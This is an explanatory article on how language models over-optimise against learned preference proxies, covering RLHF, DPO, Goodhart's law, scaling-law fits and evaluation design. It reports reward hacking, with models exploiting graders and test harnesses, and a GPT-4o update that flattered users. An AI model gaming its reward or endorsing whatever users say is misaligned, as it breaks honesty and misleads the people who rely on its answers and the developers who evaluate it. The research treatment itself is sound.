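# Over-optimisation of language models against learned preferences, and its effect on instruction-following and reasoning

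## What does it mean to over-optimise a language model against learned preferences?

A language model is over-optimised when further training raises its score on a learned measure of answer quality but makes its answers worse. Developers use such a measure, called the *preference proxy*, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. They derive the proxy from comparisons that record which of two answers is better, then train the model to score well on it. The answers improve at first, but with enough further training they can get worse while the score keeps rising. The quality the proxy should track is the *true objective*. Studies cannot measure it directly, so they estimate it using human raters, a stronger model acting as judge, or benchmarks.

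### One prompt through the pipeline

The usual pipeline took its familiar form with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the pipeline in three steps, illustrated here with the prompt "Explain in at most 50 words why the sky is blue."

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors write good answers to prompts of this kind, and the language model is trained to reproduce them word by word. InstructGPT used about 13,000 such prompts. The trained model already answers questions in roughly the right form. Preference tuning starts from this model, which is called the *reference model* and written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

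Developers then sample two answers from the reference model. Suppose answer A gives a correct explanation in 45 words, while answer B gives the same explanation in 120 words, with headings and a compliment on the question. A labeller picks A. Another might well have picked B, since Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. To gather comparisons quickly, they had labellers rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

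The second step turns these choices into a score. A *reward model* is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

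If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is σ(0.8), or 0.69. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the labeller's actual choice. This loss is 0.37 if the labeller picked A and 1.17 if the labeller picked B. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some labellers. The models correctly predicted only 72.4% of those labellers' choices and 69.6% of other labellers' choices.

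The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

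The second term penalises the KL divergence, which measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the tuned model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, if someone redraws answers until one lands in a chosen subset, the KL divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the chance that a single draw lands there. Accepting only the best 1% of answers therefore gives a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats.

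The constant β sets the penalty per nat. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of answer A from −60 to −55, a rise of 5 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5, which reduces the answer's score from 1.2 to 0.7. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers close to the reference model's and is accurate only near them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the answers varied, whereas training without it might collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. Ouyang and colleagues introduced it specifically to limit over-optimisation.

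### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues proposed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) as a shortcut to the same objective, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The derivation rests on the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. Writing the KL divergence out as an average and dividing through by −β turns the maximisation into

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{w(x,y)}\right]$$

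The denominator, $w(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, is the reference model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These products do not sum to one, so the next move is to divide them by their total, $Z(x)$. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between π and this normalised distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which π cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible model is

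$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In this formula, the optimum also depends heavily on β. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{8}$, or nearly 3,000, when β is 0.1, but only by about 2.2 when β is 1.

Let $\rho^*(y)$ stand for $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which the best possible model raises or lowers the reference model's probability of answer $y$. Taking logarithms and rearranging then gives the reward in terms of the model:

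$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute it. But it is the same for A and B, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. The part that survives, β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, is the *implicit reward*. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\rho_\theta$ for the same ratio computed with the model in training, the loss is

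$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject. Here is the arithmetic for the sky-blue pair, with invented log-probabilities and β = 0.1.

| Point in training | Log-probability of A | Log-probability of B | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss |
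|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as reference model) | −60 | −150 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Later | −58 | −156 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Later still | −62 | −170 | −0.2 | −2.0 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

In the second row the implicit rewards differ by 0.8, as the explicit scores did, and the log-odds of A over B have shifted by eight nats, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Each training step pushes A's log-probability up and B's down, with a weight equal to the probability the model still gives to the wrong order. This weight falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.31 and then 0.14. In the third row the loss has fallen again, but A is about seven times less likely than it was at the start. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Researchers call this fall in A's probability likelihood displacement.

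Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO over-optimises. They noticed a slight decline late in one of their dialogue experiments and asked whether it was an instance of over-optimisation.

### Preference tuning in 2026

Preference tuning is now one of several stages in post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on web text. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change. In 2022 the three steps above were the whole recipe. By 2024 open recipes such as Tülu 3 used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as matching a known answer. DeepSeek R1 made that last stage central in January 2025. In 2026 several developers train separate specialists in mathematics, code and other domains, then distil them into one general model.

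Learned preferences are still used in these recipes. Olmo 3, an open model from December 2025, has a DPO stage before training on verifiable rewards, and the final stage of DeepSeek R1's training mixes verifiable rewards with preference-trained reward models, according to Lambert's *Training Overview*. Their share of compute is harder to establish. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. That category includes both preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable and agentic tasks, and the latter probably accounts for most of it.

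The source of the comparisons has changed too. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training now hold synthetic preferences, in which a strong model rates the answers of other models. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. The larger model's answer is preferred by rule, so no labeller needs to compare the two. The "learned preferences" are then the regularities that separate a large model's writing from a small one's, and the rule is part of the preference proxy.

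### Goodhart's law and the turning point

The general idea is older than language models. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Lambert's *Over Optimization* traces the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

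*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied Goodhart's law to reward models and used "overoptimization" for the case in which too much optimisation against a learned proxy hurts the true objective. The term applies only when the proxy is still improving while the true objective is falling, so a widening gap between them is not enough.

A toy case in the same paper makes the difference plain. Let the proxy score equal the true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Picking answers with high proxy scores then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. For each point gained on the proxy, the expected gain in true quality is

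$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality on average, and selecting harder never lowers quality. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy calls this the "regressional" form of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues point out that it cannot by itself produce the declines they observed, so either the noise must behave differently from the toy case or another effect must be involved.

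One such effect is that a proxy that works for ordinary answers fails for extreme ones. Suppose that, on prompts with no word limit, labellers compared answers of 30 to 100 words and usually preferred the fuller one. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" will rank those answers well. Reinforcement learning can then push the model to write 400-word answers, a length at which the rule no longer holds but each extra paragraph still raises the score. Lambert reports failures of this type, including wordy, confident answers that score well without being helpful, and rare tokens that models repeat because of quirks in the reward model.

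A reward model approximates contractors' choices, which in turn approximate what users would want. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". OpenAI also acknowledges that human preferences can fail to reflect what people really care about. Any finding of over-optimisation therefore depends on how quality is estimated, and a different estimate can show the decline starting at a different point, or no decline at all.

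### Overfitting, reward hacking and the alignment tax

In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, a language model gets better at earning the proxy score, even on new prompts, but the score is a faulty measure of what people prefer. In overfitting, the model memorises its training examples, so it does better on them and worse on unseen examples by the same measure. Scoring the tuned model's answers to fresh prompts with the same reward model can help distinguish the two. A falling score points to overfitting, while a rising score points to over-optimisation if people like the answers less.

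InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning shows that a model can be overfitting by the usual test, loss on held-out data, while people's ratings of it improve. Ouyang and colleagues saw this loss start to worsen after one pass through the examples, but they trained for 16 passes because both the reward-model score and human ratings kept improving.

Overfitting can still contribute to over-optimisation, since a reward model that has memorised its comparisons is a worse proxy. When the same team shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch solved the problem. DPO makes overfitting and over-optimisation harder still to separate, because the same network is both the tuned model and the proxy. Repeated passes over a fixed set of pairs can make it memorise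 them and drift away from quality at the same time.

*Reward hacking* is a broader term for any case in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The reward can come from learned preferences, a game score or a software test, and the system need not have really improved first. Lambert applies the term to current models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

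An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 is a borderline case of over-optimisation. It made the model endorse almost anything a user said, and OpenAI withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's summary of the company's post-mortem, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the main rewards, while offline benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the new version. The proxy clearly missed something, but the summary contains no measurements from successive points in the training run, so it is unclear from the summary whether the model first improved and then declined.

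The *alignment tax* is a loss of ability that comes with preference tuning. Ouyang and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning their models did worse than GPT-3 on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the commonsense test HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. This decline may have begun in the first steps of training. The models did improve at what the preference comparisons targeted. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that mixing a small amount of the original training text back in removed most of the loss of ability and worked better than a stronger KL penalty.

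If a model's mathematics score falls after tuning, the drop could be due to either an alignment tax or over-optimisation. Telling them apart requires comparing the mathematics score with the proxy score at several points during the run.

### The tests

Seven benchmarks carry most of the evidence on chat, instruction-following and reasoning.

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 open-ended instructions | A judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's; the result is a win rate |
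| IFEval | Prompts with 25 kinds of checkable constraint, such as a word count or a required keyword | A program checks each constraint |
| IFBench | The same idea with 58 new constraints, to see whether the skill carries over | A program checks each constraint |
| GSM8K | Primary-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic | Match with the known final number |
| MATH | Problems from secondary-school competitions | Match with the known final answer |
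| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 15 hard problems per paper | Match with a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles that ask, for instance, who lives in which house | Match with the unique solution |

Some of these scores need careful interpretation. The two AIME papers each year have 30 problems in total, so one problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. AlpacaEval's judge has biases that a model can learn to satisfy, and the best known is a bias towards longer answers. Lambert recalls a 7-billion-parameter model that appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval in April 2024 but did not outperform it in real use. AlpacaEval's developers added a correction for length after such cases. An answer can also score well on judged chat quality but fail to follow a precise instruction. For the sky-blue prompt, a judge that favours long,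 well-formatted answers may prefer B, while an IFEval-style check of the 50-word limit passes A and fails B.

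## How is the gap between the proxy and the true objective measured?

A study of over-optimisation needs two curves from the same training run, one showing the proxy score and the other an estimate of true quality. Training already computes the proxy score. To estimate true quality, researchers use human ratings, scores from a larger reward model, win rates from a judge model, or benchmarks whose answers a program can check.

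### Human ratings

The best-known early result with human raters comes from OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). The researchers tuned a series of models against one fixed reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the KL penalty so that some models stayed close to the reference model and others moved far from it. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with those the original posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, labellers liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted further gains.

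OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* quotes an over-optimised summary of a Reddit post in which a 28-year-old asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in swearing. The best summaries, by contrast, had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones, so the reward model was useful up to about the top of the range that people produce.

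Human ratings are the closest of the four yardsticks to what developers want, but people disagree. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Raters also have tastes that not every user shares. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. Controlling for length reduced the largest model's win rate against the human-written summaries from about 70% to 65%.

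The main obstacle is the number of comparisons needed. A win rate near 50% from 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Plotting a curve from 20 such win rates takes 20,000 comparisons, nearly a third of the 64,832 that the whole summarisation project collected. Few studies can collect that many for every reward model they want to test.

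### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labellers by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in their place. They treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the true objective.

1. A GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's example answers, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for validation.
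3. They trained proxy reward models on these labels, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised answers against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score along the way.

The researchers optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty; adding one had much the same effect as stopping early. Best-of-n involves no training: the language model generated n answers to a prompt, and the researchers kept the one the proxy scored highest. They shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

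This design allows as many measurements as computing resources permit, and the true objective is not in dispute because the experimenters defined it. However, the gold model is itself only a learned approximation, and it can score answers wrongly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked best out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, at 0.55, higher than the sponge's score. Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of isolated mistakes like this, but not of faults that the gold model and the proxy share. Gao and colleagues list the gap between labels and real human intent as the main thing their set-up leaves out.

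Researchers still use gold models to measure the gap. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on Reddit votes for short stories and used it to grade models being trained to write stories. It agreed with 79% of held-out votes, but those votes were on stories written by people, so this agreement does not establish that the gold model judges well once training has changed how a language model writes.

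Raychev and colleagues' main result was that judges which give a verdict at once usually train better writers than judges which reason first, but two of their checks suggest caution. A different judge model preferred stories by writers trained with the immediate-verdict judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories written at that group's gold-rated peak opened with the same line. A gold model that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect such repetition across prompts.

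### Judge models and checkable answers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO. In place of a gold reward, it used the tuned model's win rate against the human answers in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. The fit can only be approximate, because a win rate must stay between 0% and 100% while the curve falls without limit.

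A language-model judge is cheap to run and can rate open-ended answers of any kind, but it has biases, such as the preference for longer answers on AlpacaEval. The risk of a misleading result is greatest when the judge, or a closely related model, also labelled the training pairs, because its win rate then partly measures the proxy again. A decline under such a judge is good evidence of over-optimisation, since the shared bias tends to hide declines, but an improvement is weak evidence that quality has risen.

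Benchmarks with checkable answers don't rely on a judge's preferences, which a model could learn to exploit, but they measure only some of what makes a response good. A mathematics test doesn't measure whether the explanation was clear, and a program that looks for the final answer in a fixed place can mark a correct solution wrong after training has changed the model's formatting. Benchmarks also have sampling error. A score of 60% on 500 problems has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a one-point drop between two stages of training could easily be noise.

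A benchmark is also a poor stand-in for the true objective if it measures something the labellers weren't judging. If they compared answers for tone and helpfulness, for example, the reward model was never a proxy for skill at competition mathematics. A fall in the mathematics score may still matter a great deal to users, but it looks more like an alignment tax than over-optimisation.

### KL divergence as the amount of optimisation

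Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence from the starting model as the horizontal axis of these curves. Training steps are a poor choice because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate and batch size, and best-of-n has no steps.

For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone. Rank every answer that the starting model might give to a prompt by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume there are no ties. The rank $u$ of a single draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank with density $n u^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

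$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of n draws. Sixteen draws give 1.8 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws.

Gao and colleagues wrote their curves in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and a result by Aouad and colleagues helps explain why the square root is natural. Suppose the quality of the starting model's answers has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any positive number $t$, a standard inequality limits the gain in average quality from any method that moves the model by a given KL divergence:

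$$\text{gain} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

Choosing the $t$ that minimises the right-hand side gives an upper bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ on the gain in average quality. At 4 nats, no method can raise average quality by more than 2.8 standard deviations, and doubling that bound takes 16 nats. Best-of-n comes close to the bound if its proxy is perfect. Picking the best of 148 draws uses 4 nats and gains about 2.6 standard deviations.

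### The two curves and where they peak

With an imperfect proxy the gold score falls away from the ceiling. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are positive, differ between the two methods, and change smoothly with the size of the reward model. Roughly, $a$ determines how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how strongly it later declines.

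Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = \frac{a^2}{4b^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = e^{2(a/b-1)}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*$$

The formulas also give the point at which the gold score falls back to zero. Best-of-n reaches it at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak gold score. Reinforcement learning reaches it at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty. If that held throughout, a run would lose its whole gain after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

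Invented coefficients for best-of-n make the shape easier to see. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to about 148 draws. The last column assumes that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of $d$.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.63 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
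| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 2.92 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 3.80 |

The top of the curve is very flat. Going from 16 draws to 148 raises the gold score by only 0.10, and going from 148 to 1,000 lowers it by 0.05. If each average came from 1,000 separate prompts, the standard error of that last difference would be about 0.045, since the gold scores have a variance of one. A study that ended at 1,000 draws would probably report a plateau. At 60,000 draws the over-optimisation is clear, with a third of the gain lost, but the answers are still much better than the starting model's. They would fall back to its level only at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws.

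Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws and only then collected data up to 60,000. The new points fell close to the predicted curve. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. A fit to the early part of a run extended to the later part, but the researchers had already seen whole runs when they chose the formula. It cannot be right near the start, where it has an infinite slope. They kept it because alternatives with a finite slope there extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rises roughly but not exactly in proportion to $d$.

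### Why KL divergence cannot compare training methods

KL divergence gives smooth, repeatable curves for a single method, but the same number of nats can mean very different amounts of optimisation in different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. In OpenAI's experience with tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. In the invented example above, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats.

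The difference arises because KL divergence counts every change in the distribution of answers, including those unrelated to reward. Suppose the starting model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly" and the tuned model opens all of them that way. That change adds 4.6 nats but may not affect quality. Best-of-n makes few such changes because it only picks among answers that the starting model already gives. Reinforcement learning accumulates incidental changes over thousands of updates, each of which builds on the last.

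In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an extreme example of a large KL divergence with almost no gain in reward. They searched for token strings that the reward model Starling 7B would score highly and found a nonsensical one that Llama 2-chat would almost never write. A model that behaved like Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and wrote this string the other 1% would be more than 13 nats from Llama 2-chat, but its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher.

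The proxy score is a better common axis than KL divergence for comparing optimisation methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries with the same average reward to be of similar quality, although the PPO models had moved further from the reference model. Gao and colleagues' two methods also looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold and then peaked at a higher gold score. A claim that one method over-optimises less than another at the same KL divergence is therefore hard to interpret without the proxy scores.

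### What noise alone would predict

Ordinary noise in the proxy, which would lead hard selection to choose lucky errors, is not enough to explain the decline. In the toy case of regressional Goodhart, expected quality rises linearly with the proxy score, and the slope (the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the proxy) is positive however large the noise.

If quality and noise have equal variances, best-of-n raises quality by about 1.2 standard deviations at 16 draws, 1.9 at 148, 2.3 at 1,000 and 3.0 at 60,000. These gains are always about 0.7 times what a perfect proxy would give, but they never turn into losses.

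Gao and colleagues proved the straight-line result for normally distributed errors and, approximately, for small bounded ones. Kwa and colleagues showed that the effect of harder selection on quality depends on the shape of the error's distribution. If very large errors are sufficiently rare, as in a normal distribution, harder selection can raise quality without limit. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are uncommon but not extremely rare, the answers with the highest proxy scores are mostly ordinary answers with a very large error, and average quality drops back to that of the starting model. Heavy-tailed errors can therefore make quality rise and then fall.

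Two arguments count against heavy-tailed noise as the usual cause. First, Kwa and colleagues found that Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed, as were a smaller reward model's scores for random text. This makes heavy-tailed errors unlikely in these models, but it isn't conclusive because the scores combine quality and error. Second, if the error is independent of quality, a better answer is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one, so selecting on the proxy cannot push average quality below its starting level. Quality can fall below that level only if the errors depend on the answer itself, as when a reward model keeps rewarding length after length has stopped helping.

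Gao and colleagues attribute the constant difference in slope between the proxy score and the $a$ term to noise, and most of the $b$ term to the proxy failing on answers unlike those it was trained on. In the table above, the gap between proxy and gold at 60,000 draws is 3.13. If they are right, about 0.63 of that comes from noise and 2.50 from failures on unfamiliar answers, but they did not test this interpretation separately.

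### The size of the tuned model

Gao and colleagues found that the size of the language model had little effect on over-optimisation, although a larger model might be expected to find the flaws in a reward model sooner. They compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters using the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and again using a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger model started from a better position and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. One explanation they offer is that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to reweighting the answers that the starting model already gives, and that this reweighting is the same for a larger model, even though its answers are better to begin with.

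That comparison covers only two sizes, and one of the 2026 experiments suggests the opposite. Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing models of four sizes with an online version of DPO, in which a judge model compares new pairs of stories from the model as it trains. With a judge that reasons before its verdict, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the 460 recorded steps, the 4-billion-parameter model at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter model at around step 130. The two findings do not directly conflict, because one locates the peak by KL divergence and the other by training steps, and the judges and training methods also differ. But a developer who takes a stopping point in steps from a small model and applies it to a large one could train the large model well past its peak.

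### Which experiments can show a turning point

Comparing a model only before and after preference tuning cannot show over-optimisation, because two measurements don't reveal whether quality peaked between them. In the worked example, comparing a single draw with the best of 60,000 would show a gain of 0.66 but miss that a gain of 1.00 had been available. A drop between the two measurements is also ambiguous, because quality may have risen and then collapsed, or declined from the first step.

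In the story-writing experiments, two writer models learned from reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters, one an off-the-shelf model and the other trained for the task. At the final step, 460, the writer with the off-the-shelf judge was ahead, with a gold Elo rating of 542 against 501. But the writer with the trained judge had earlier peaked at 803, higher than the other ever reached. On the usual Elo scale, its 302-point drop from that peak means that its peak version would beat its final version about 85% of the time. Evaluating only the final models would have led to the wrong conclusion about which judge could produce the better writer.

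One design that can reveal such a peak evaluates snapshots from a single run, as Raychev and colleagues did every 10 steps. Another sweeps a setting that controls how hard the optimisation pushes, as Stiennon and colleagues did with the KL penalty. A sweep over n is especially economical. From one batch of $N$ answers to a prompt, ranked from worst to best by the proxy, the chance that the answer in position $k$ wins a random subset of size $n$ is

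$$\binom{k-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}$$

Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score for every n up to $N$, so a single batch of 60,000 answers is enough to plot the whole curve. A sweep over training settings requires a full training run for each point, and differences between runs add to the noise.

The highest of 47 noisy snapshots probably scored well partly by chance, so treating it as the peak exaggerates both the peak's height and the fall that follows. Raychev and colleagues therefore also averaged each run's five best snapshots, which reduced the average advantage of the verdict-only judges from 126 Elo points to 107. A cleaner remedy is to choose the peak on one set of prompts and measure its height on another. Measurements also have to continue well past the suspected peak. The two smallest story-writing models performed best near the end of the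 recorded steps, so their curves don't show whether a decline was about to begin.

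## Does DPO show the same rise and fall?

DPO shows the same rise and fall, at least in models of up to about seven billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues left the question open when they introduced the method in 2023. DPO might have avoided the problem because it has no separate reward model for training to exploit. A year later, Rafailov and others tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* by training open models from the Pythia family on human comparisons. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model.

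### The Pythia experiments

The task was again to summarise Reddit posts. Each model first learned from example summaries, then made one pass (an epoch) through about 92,000 labelled pairs. The researchers tested all 63 combinations of three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), seven values of β and three loss functions. They evaluated each model four times during training and once at the end. Each time, the model summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo chose between its summary and the one in the dataset, shown in random order because judge models tend to favour one position.

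All three loss functions depend on a single number for each pair, the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers:

$$u = \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)$$

They differ in how hard they push the two answers apart at a given gap. In this table, the push is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed, so a negative value means the loss pulls the answers back together.

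| Method | Loss | Push at u = 0 | Push at u = 1 | Push at u = 2 | Push at u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(u)$ | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) | $\max(0,\,1-u)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | $(u-1)^2$ | 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 |

DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, but it never reaches zero, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches 1, while IPO treats 1 as a target and corrects any overshoot. The gap is β times the increase in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Reaching 1 therefore takes an increase of 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01, so a small β constrains the model only loosely.

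With all three losses, the win rate of the models' summaries rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. Most of the loosely constrained runs with the 6.9-billion-parameter model reached their highest win rates within the first 25% of the epoch. Their win rates then fell while the KL divergence kept rising. At 128 pairs per update, a quarter of the epoch is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still rising to its full value for the first 150 of them.

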